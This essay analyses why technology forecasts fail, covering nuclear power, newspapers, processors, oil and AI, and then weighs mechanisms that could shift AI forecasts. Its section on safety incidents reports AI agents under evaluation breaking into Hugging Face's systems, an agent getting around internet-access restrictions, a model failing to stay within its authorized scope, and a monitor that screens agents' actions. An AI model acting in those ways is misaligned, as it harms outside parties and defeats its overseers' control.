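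The argument became much more specific in 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss fell predictably as developers increased its size, data and computing. With $C$ as the amount of computing, used efficiently,

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and a million times as much halves it. That year the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that larger models of the same kind would keep gaining general abilities, and that OpenAI was betting on this while most of the field doubted it. He was right about the direction, but neither his essay nor the formula predicted when models would reach any particular exam score, because a small fall in loss can accompany a large jump in one ability and none in another.

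Extrapolating from size alone could also mislead. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the MATH test in 2021, they calculated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40% if existing trends continued. Minerva passed 40% the next year with $5.4 \times 10^{11}$ parameters. The researchers' doubts about size alone were reasonable, since PaLM did poorly without extra training, but they did not anticipate how much that training and other additions would help.

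Most specialists remained sceptical of the stronger claims. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language researchers in mid-2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. Someone could reject that statement and still expect rapid progress, so the survey doesn't show that the other 83% would have made poor forecasts.

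## What the cases share, and how often such warnings prove right

In all six cases, someone had publicly described at least part of the mechanism before it overturned the forecast. But the mechanism explains nearly all of the error in only two cases, the official oil projections and the roadmap for clock speeds. Many similar warnings have proved wrong, including a prediction that the internet would collapse in 1996. The best study of past costs suggests that trends usually continue, but it omits some technologies whose trends broke. The signs that might have identified the mechanism in the six cases also appear in most of the false alarms, so they give little help in judging which warnings are right.

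### The six cases side by side

The table gives one forecast per case, with the outcome in brackets. The newspaper figure assumes a constant share of the economy.

| Forecast | What held | What else failed | Mechanism | Who named it | Years until it took effect | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: 1,200 GW in the US by 2000 (98) | Cheap fuel | Electricity demand | Changes to half-built plants | Atomic Energy Commission, 1968 | 0 | Under 60% |
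| Newspapers: \$69 billion of print advertising in 2009 (\$24.8 billion) | Revenue from readers | Retail and national advertising | Free online listings | McLuhan, 1964 | About 40 | About half |
| Processors: 11.5 GHz in 2010 (3.6) | Transistor counts | Little | Voltage that stopped falling | Dennard and colleagues, 1974; Gelsinger, 2001 | 30; 3 | Almost all |
| Airliners: 1,200 by 1990 (14) | Time saved over oceans | Fuel and seat costs, airport noise | Sonic boom | Lundberg, early 1960s | About 10 | About 20% |
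| Oil: 1.9 billion barrels in 2019 (4.5) | Output of ordinary wells | Little | Fractured horizontal wells in shale | Gonzalez, 1957, as "better techniques" only | About 50 | All |
| AI: 12.7% on the MATH test in 2022 (50.3%) | Number of tasks done by 2023 | Dates for games and physical tasks | General training on text | Branwen, 2020 | 2 | Part |

The cases differ most in the last column. Correcting for the mechanism makes the clock forecast nearly accurate but leaves the nuclear and newspaper forecasts too high by a factor of two or three. The sonic boom was not a dominant mechanism, despite its reputation.

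The warnings with usable numbers came from inside the organizations that made or used the forecasts, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, Intel and the FAA. Outsiders such as McLuhan, Gonzalez and Branwen got the direction right but gave no date. For nuclear power and processors, then, forecasters needed to use a number they already had in the forecast, rather than find a more imaginative critic.

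A long lead time is mostly a sign that the warning was vague. A forecaster who acts on such a warning at once can do badly for decades, even if the warning eventually proves right, as Knight-Ridder's Viewtron service and Gonzalez's estimate of American oil both showed.

### Warnings that failed

Six well-known cases can't show how often such warnings come true, because people remember these cases for their surprising outcomes. Suppose experts issue 200 warnings that some mechanism will overturn a trend, 20 come true, and historians write mainly about those 20. Anyone who then picks six famous cases will probably find six correct warnings, even though only 10% of all the warnings came true. To measure the rate, a researcher would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. Without such a list, it helps to look at some warnings that failed.

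In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would collapse during 1996. One of his reasons was that flat monthly fees could not pay for the capacity that growing traffic would need. The danger was real, since in October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, a few hundred metres apart, had fallen by a factor of about a thousand. Computers that received no acknowledgement sent their data again, which worsened the congestion and caused more data to be lost. Engineers responded by changing the software so that computers slowed down when data went missing.

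Several providers did suffer long failures in 1996, and America Online was down for 19 hours in August. But the number of computers connected to the internet grew by more than half that year. In 1997 Metcalfe blended his column with water and ate it in front of an audience.

Predictions that transistors would stop shrinking have failed more often. Around 1980 many engineers expected optical lithography, which prints circuits with light, to reach its limit at features of about one micrometre. The smallest feature it can print is roughly

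$$R = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $\mathrm{NA}$ measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k_1$ depends on the rest of the process. A machine of that time used 436-nanometre light with an $\mathrm{NA}$ of 0.28. With $k_1$ at 0.8, it could print features of about 1,250 nanometres. Three decades later, machines with 193-nanometre light, an $\mathrm{NA}$ of 1.35 and a $k_1$ of 0.28 could print 40 nanometres. The shorter wavelength contributed a factor of only 2.3 to this 31-fold improvement. Better lenses and processes contributed the rest, and anyone who reasoned from the wavelength alone would have missed it.

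The warnings about shrinking may yet come true, since memory cells in particular have shrunk little in recent generations of chips. It would have been hard to choose the right warning in 2001, because the roadmap marked many targets in red, meaning that the industry had no known way of manufacturing them. Engineers overcame a large number of those obstacles, but the voltage problem stopped clock speeds from rising.

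The claim that television would finish cinema is harder to judge. Estimates of weekly attendance at American cinemas fell from around 90 million in the late 1940s to around 40 million in 1960. More than half of that drop had happened by 1950, when only about one household in ten had a television, so the move to the suburbs and the post-war baby boom must have contributed. Ticket sales reached a low in the early 1970s and nearly doubled by 2002. The prediction was wrong if it meant that cinemas would close, but it was a fairly good warning that audiences would shrink, and a forecaster who ignored it would have badly overestimated attendance.

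Craig and colleagues point out that a warning counted as a failure may have been useful, because predicting trouble can lead people to prevent it. This probably happened in lithography, where the industry used its lists of obstacles to decide what research to fund. There is less reason to think Metcalfe's column had this effect, because providers were already adding capacity to serve paying customers.

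### How often cost trends continue

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simple forecast that a technology's cost will keep changing at its recent average rate. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and used 53 of them. For each possible past date, they calculated the trend from the six latest yearly figures at that date and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

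Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If the forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is proportional to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The $\tau$ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the $\tau^2/m$ term from misjudging the trend. With $m = 5$, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead.

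The actual errors grew at about this rate, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the fact that one year's change tends to resemble the last. They found little evidence of the extreme errors that frequent, sharp breaks would have caused. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. They concluded that trends do break, but not so badly or so often that forecasting becomes useless. For solar panels, the model gave about a 5% chance that prices in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

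Their results also show roughly how unusual the clock-speed error was. They found that fast-improving technologies fluctuate more from year to year. If clock speed behaved like the costs in their sample, a forecaster who had 16 years of data and extended a trend as steep as the roadmap's by nine years would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. The roadmap was off by a factor of 3.2. By this standard its error was larger than typical but not extraordinary, even though a physical limit had permanently ended the trend. The comparison is imperfect because it applies a result about costs to speed, and because the 1990s clock trend may have been steadier than most. Still, a real break in a trend can be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations for several years.

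The study probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs of those 13 had not clearly fallen over the whole record. The 13 included nuclear electricity and crude oil, the only two of the 66 whose costs rose on average. A forecaster in 1965 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Commercial nuclear electricity appeared in 1956 and practical solar cells in 1958. By 2013, the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled.

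Chemicals make up almost three-quarters of the remaining technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those records stop before the 1973 oil embargo, which raised the cost of the raw material for many of the products. Farmer and Lafond report that removing parts of the data made little difference to their results, but removing data can't show how the missing years would have affected them.

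A trend that holds for decades does not confirm the forecaster's explanation of it. Lafond and colleagues showed that when production grows steadily, a forecast based on cumulative production is almost the same as one based only on time. The two differ clearly only if production speeds up and slows down. A forecaster can therefore be right for years while assuming the wrong mechanism, and find out only when conditions change.

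### Sudden jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for breaks in the other direction. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump arrived 95 years early.

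The researchers examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. Many of the older records were sparse or erratic, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend. By that stricter test, 12 trends, or 32%, had a jump of at least a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

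They had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general. That figure also covers very long periods. On average a trend had 0.001 clear, century-sized jumps a year, which would imply about a 2% chance of one during a 20-year forecast. The average includes centuries in which little happened, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the chance for a modern technology could be higher.

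This count leaves out stalls and declines. Nuclear power, newspapers, processors and airliners would not have counted as jumps, because all four fell short of their forecasts. The number of trends whose growth rate changed sharply may be a better comparison for some of these cases. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found 15 such trends among the 38, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should not expect the old rate to resume.

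Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. A builder who cares about one feature can increase it at the expense of others. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. Forecasts of a single feature should therefore have wider margins of error than forecasts of cost or overall usefulness.

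Some celebrated inventions hardly moved the trends they supposedly overturned. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 moderately improved on a record that was already rising quickly. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend covered just two years. Someone who knew only that these inventions were famous could have written a convincing account of each as a dominant mechanism.

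### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), a panel scored them. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

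About 45% of the forecasts passed, though Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but notes that they gave a separate list of less likely innovations odds of up to five to one, or about 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list was more likely than that. He also warns that some forecasts were too vague to judge well, and that nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same list, so it is hard to say whether 45% was a poor result.

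Accuracy differed widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications were correct, including those about business use of computers and satellite television broadcasts to homes. In every other field, fewer than about half were correct. The judges gave their lowest ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. Albright attributes the difference to the steady rise in capability and fall in cost already visible in computing in 1967, and advises forecasters to look for similar trends.

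That advice is sound for the kind of forecast he scored. Businesses could use computers everywhere whether processors ran at 1 GHz or 10 GHz, so a forecast of widespread use could be right despite a large error in the underlying trend. The deadline also favored computing forecasts, because it fell four years before clock speeds stalled. Extending trends is not enough by itself, however. The blogger Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists, scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% accuracy, although Kurzweil relies heavily on exponential trends. Luu thinks Kurzweil also interprets the evidence too generously.

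*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to comparing warnings of change with forecasts of continuity. It checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not clearly more or less accurate than predictions of change, and expertise in the subject made no difference. Most of the predictions were verbal rather than extrapolated from measured costs, which may be why continuity did less well than Farmer and Lafond found.

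### Outdated assumptions

Assumption drag, or keeping an assumption after conditions change, is part of William Ascher's more general explanation of why forecasts fail. In *Forecasting* (1978), he reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of American population, economic growth, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's core assumptions, meaning its basic picture of the conditions in which a trend will develop, matter far more than its method. A simple model is often good enough when those assumptions are right, but even a sophisticated one can't make up for wrong assumptions.

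A later study of German economic forecasts, *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions* (Engelke, Heinisch and Schult, 2019), gives partial support. It compared forecasts of economic output with the assumptions behind them. More than 75% of the squared errors moved together with errors in the assumptions. But if all the assumptions had been correct, the typical error would have fallen only about a quarter, from 1.52% to 1.13%. These were also short-range economic forecasts, which may behave differently from long-range technology forecasts.

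The processor forecasts fit Ascher's claim best, because one outdated assumption about voltage explains almost all of their error. The oil projections fit too, since forecasters kept assuming that domestic supply was limited. Nuclear planners relied on assumptions from the 1960s that costs would fall with experience and electricity use would keep growing quickly. Newspapers assumed that local advertisers had nowhere else to advertise, and AI forecasters mostly assumed that each task would need its own system.

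The airliner forecast fits this pattern less well. Officials examined the assumption that worried people most, about flights over land, but their assumptions about costs and demand proved wrong. Those assumptions were not yet outdated in 1967, because the Boeing 747 had not flown and oil was still cheap.

The forecasting method also affected the results in some cases. The roadmap's engineers calculated clock speed separately from power, and a change of wording moved some dates in the 2016 AI survey by more than a decade. Motives can distort a forecast too. According to Craig and colleagues, the Atomic Energy Commission designed a 1962 forecast of electricity demand to help sell nuclear plants, and its staff relied on their own judgment to estimate nuclear power's share of the market.

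Ascher's claim is also hard to refute. Hudson and Jorgenson's energy model probably failed because it could not represent technology that improved in response to the economy. Critics could call that either a bad method or a bad core assumption. The claim is most useful as advice to write the assumptions down and ask when someone last checked them. Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst, similarly told Berkeley Lab that every forecast has hidden assumptions and that the best forecasters make them explicit.

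Past accuracy is not a reliable guide to future accuracy. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, points out that a model can pass short-term tests, reproduce the past and agree with rival models, and still fail when conditions change. Modellers choose its parameters to match the past, and rival models may share the same mistake.

### Signs that also appear in false alarms

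The six cases suggest four signs that a mechanism might dominate a forecast: changing the relevant assumption changes the result substantially, the effect grows as the technology spreads or advances, early data move against the forecast, and the mechanism affects several components at once. The table applies these signs to the cases and to four warnings that failed at least in part. Three of these warnings are described above, and the fourth is *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that predicted economic collapse. Some entries are debatable.

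| | Large swing in a sensitivity test | Grows with scale | Early data against the forecast | Several components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online classifieds | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Processor heat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sonic boom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shale | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| General AI training | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
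| *Internet collapse* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *End of transistor shrinking* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Television against cinema* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *The Limits to Growth* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every row has a large swing, as expected, because people rarely publish warnings about things that would make no difference. A sensitivity test measures how much a mechanism would matter if it occurred, not how likely it is to occur. It can still help a forecaster decide which assumptions to investigate first, but it can't test a mechanism that the model leaves out, because there is no assumption to change.

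In almost as many cases, the problem grows with scale. Congestion gets worse with traffic, and printing chips gets harder as their features shrink. But a growing technology also attracts more money and engineers to solve its problems, and a warning based only on the growing problem leaves this out.

Whether a mechanism would affect several components of a forecast also doesn't distinguish the warnings that proved right from those that didn't. A collapse of the internet would have ruined forecasts of users, sales and speed at once. *The Limits to Growth* linked population, food, industry and pollution, and those links made its predicted collapse look convincing. An effect on several components is better evidence of how large a forecast's error could be than of how likely the error is.

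Early data seemed the most promising sign that a warning would prove right, but it appears clearly in three of the six cases and three of the four failed warnings. Two of the failed warnings seemed to gain support when internet providers had long outages in 1996 and when the price of oil quadrupled soon after *The Limits to Growth* came out. But the national figures showed no early sign of shale's effect, because American oil output was still falling in 2005, as forecasters expected.

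In several cases the useful early data came from a smaller series than the one people were forecasting. Supply voltages levelled off while clock speeds were still rising, Craigslist's traffic grew while newspaper advertising was near its peak, and gas output from the Barnett Shale grew while total American production was flat.

Grace describes two historical jumps that a forecaster could have anticipated in this way. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster as their range increased, and the first to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Intercontinental missiles were similar, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to go that far. Someone who had plotted the range of rockets in the early 1950s could have predicted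 roughly when the record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would jump. This works only if the forecaster knows which small series to watch, and most fast-growing small series never overtake anything.

Such signs are weak evidence. Suppose that 10 of every 100 warnings come true, and that a sign appears in all 10 of those but also in three-quarters of the 90 false alarms. About 78 warnings then show the sign, and 10 of them come true, so seeing the sign raises the probability that a warning is right from 10% to only 13%. To raise it to 50%, the sign would have to appear in just one in nine false alarms.

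The groups differ more in whether anyone had both a reason and a way to counter the mechanism. Internet providers earned money by adding capacity. Chip makers could change the light, the lens or the process. When resources became scarce, high prices rewarded anyone who found more or used less. By contrast, chip designers could not change how leakage depends on temperature, and newspapers could not fund themselves with free listings. At nuclear sites, the normal response to a problem was extra checks and redesigns, which lengthened the delay. Shale drilling and general AI training increased output, so the companies involved had good reason to speed them up.

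This difference comes from ten examples whose outcomes are already known, and it would need testing on others. It can also mislead. For almost three decades, physicists thought the leading theory of superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, ruled them out above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C), and nobody had a way round that limit. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached it, and a year later another passed 90 kelvin. A forecaster in 1985 would have had as much reason to trust the 30-kelvin limit as engineers in 2001 had to trust the 60-millivolt limit on transistor leakage, which still holds for ordinary transistors.

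## Which mechanism could dominate today's AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts extend a measured trend, such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Four mechanisms could speed up or slow these trends: AI that accelerates AI research, shortages of chips and power, safety incidents that lead to pauses and rules, and falling prices that reduce the revenue paying for growth. The newest evidence is strongest for the first mechanism. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that models at Anthropic had been improving almost twice as fast as before October 2025. This estimate doesn't show that the speed-up will sustain itself. Which mechanism matters most also depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

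### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the argument that progress would keep accelerating once an AI system could do all of this research itself. That would happen only if each improvement sped up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

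Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that data can test. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified notation, it requires

$$r \times e \times s > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms' efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The second term, $e$, is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The third, $s$, is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, meaning they need about 37% as much computing for the same result.

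Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and $s$ to be about 6.5. With these values, each point must raise research effort by at least 15% to keep progress from slowing. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. With $r$ at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, so those 4.5 points must double research effort to maintain the pace.

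Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise in productivity at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported being four times as productive with Claude, and 9% growth per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated, so the true figure is probably lower, but they think it is rising. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine economists, call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

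The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times rather than 4. With those figures, Cunningham and colleagues' calculation makes the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which largely overlaps with Naam's range.

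But the conclusion that the loop is too weak also depends on $r$. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, not three. That would make $r$ about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which the 9% estimate exceeds. One could equally well argue that $r$ is lower and the threshold higher, because research effort may have been growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

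By Anthropic's own figures, AI's role in its research is growing quickly. The company rates its work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous.

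To build the measure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. A model rating its own contribution may be biased, although a constant bias could not produce so steep a rise. The 26% share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that work had taken up 26% of researchers' time, and Claude did it instantly but gave no other help, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

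In September Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came close to finding one. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

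Unreleased models strengthened the case that AI progress is accelerating. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. One of Naam's arguments in September was that progress showed no sign of accelerating, which was a fair reading of the public data but now looks weaker.

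METR's estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of the tests had clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the 80% without the evidence.

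Even a correct estimate of 1.9 would not settle whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a loop can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid even if the loop does not amplify itself.

How much each new model adds might be a better clue. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, a gain of five points doubles research effort. If the two models are less than five points apart and the employees are right, the loop has already passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But a workforce that was really 12 times as productive should have accelerated progress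 by more than 1.9 times, so either the employees exaggerate or Anthropic is limited by something other than labour.

Faster research could also improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics to improve just as suddenly, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Naam disagrees, arguing in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. If he is right, AI companies can't make up for a lack of good ideas by running more agents.

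### Shortages of chips, power and experiments

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If AI can propose a thousand times as many experiments but the company can run only three times as many, most of the proposals will have to wait. The shortage matters less if better judgement about which experiments to run reduces the number needed. Researchers have tried to estimate this effect from past spending, but the results are inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing the question directly.

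Some algorithms also help only when they have enough computing behind them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model,

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing used in training. Suppose $A$ and $T$ are both 100, so $C$ is 10,000. If AI researchers raise $A$ to 1,000 while $T$ stays at 100, $C$ does not change. In the usual model, $C = A \times T$, it would rise tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that the usual model is wrong, because past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. But developers may have found such algorithms because they were planning ever larger runs. If computing ran short, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work without it.

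A rough calculation shows how much a shortage could slow progress. Training computing has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, computing supplied about 58% of the combined growth. Suppose the length of tasks AI can do depends on the two combined, and currently doubles every four months. If growth in computing fell from 4.5-fold to about 1.5-fold a year, each doubling would take about seven months. A smaller fall would have the same effect if it also slowed the search for better algorithms.

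Some signs of physical and political limits have appeared. Local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to \$85 billion. These figures alone don't show a shortage, because developers may have built elsewhere. High-quality data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI can easily generate practice problems in mathematics or coding, where it can check the answers, but that other fields may need new methods that learn more from less data.

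*Lossy self-improvement*, a post on Nathan Lambert's blog Interconnects, makes the broadest version of the argument. It predicts that AI will become central to AI research, but that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste, making progress look more linear than exponential. METR, however, found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

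According to The Decoder, Anthropic also thinks that energy and chip limits are unlikely to stop progress, because it sees no flattening so far. A smooth trend is weak evidence for this, since processor clock speeds also rose steadily before they stalled. Bottlenecks can also appear suddenly. Once Claude was writing most of the code at Anthropic, the company's engineers could not review it fast enough.

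### Safety incidents, pauses and rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Training to prepare its latest models for release stopped for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until late August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

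Each pause probably delayed progress by less than its own length, because researchers could keep working on other projects, and two weeks is only 4% of a year. A pause at one company also does little to slow the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic made this argument when it called for a way to slow or pause development in several countries at once, with outside checks on compliance.

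Support for preparing to slow AI research has grown. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. Fist and Khan recommend preparing such tools now, as long as doing so would cause little harm if the risk turned out to be small. President Trump called fears about AI's risks a hoax and rejected new rules, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would set a safe pace on their own. A long pause would need either a change of policy in Washington or an agreement among competitors, and so far neither has happened.

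The rules adopted so far focus more on oversight than on changes to the models. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor, but no court can enforce it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Audits and reports take staff time, but training can usually continue in the meantime.

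Rules raised the cost of reactors most when they forced utilities to rebuild half-finished plants. AI companies can often avoid that kind of rework by adding safeguards outside the model. Anthropic passes every action its internal agents take through a monitor, which blocked about one in 47,000 actions in August. A company can add or tighten such a monitor without retraining a model. Software also has no poured concrete to tear out, and a company can apply one correction to every copy of a model.

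Rework is harder to avoid when the fault lies in how the model behaves. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. Correcting that may require further training, and a new legal standard for behaviour could make further training necessary for many models at once.

Short training runs would not protect companies from delays if such rules came often. Under the formula used earlier for reactors, three new requirements a year that each delayed work by about five weeks would make every generation of models take 43% longer, whether it was planned to take six months or five years. No one has imposed requirements on AI companies at that rate, and for now the companies write most of the rules themselves.

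### Falling prices and cheap rivals

AI companies could use what AI earns to buy more chips, but how many they can buy depends on the price they can charge for its work. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an optimistic example in which a chip costs \$2 an hour to run and does work worth \$20 or even \$200. The profit pays for more chips, which do more work. This assumes that the chip's owner can keep charging \$20. If a rival offers the same work for \$3 and the owner has to match it, customers gain most of the value, and only \$1 an hour remains to pay for the next chip.

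Stanford HAI's 2025 *AI Index Report* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from \$20 to \$0.07 per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Yet AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Falling prices reduce revenue only if usage grows too slowly to make up for them. If the average price fell tenfold in a year, for example, revenue would triple only if customers bought 30 times as much. But the average price falls more slowly than the price of a given level of ability, because many customers move to newer, more expensive models.

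How long companies can charge more for the newest models depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Open-weight models are the cheapest rivals, because anyone can download and run them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Its ratings come from people who compare two models' answers. The ratings of Anthropic's and DeepSeek's best models imply that people would prefer Anthropic's about 61% of the time. Four closed developers were within 25 rating points of one another, which implies that people would prefer one developer's model to another's at most 54% of the time.

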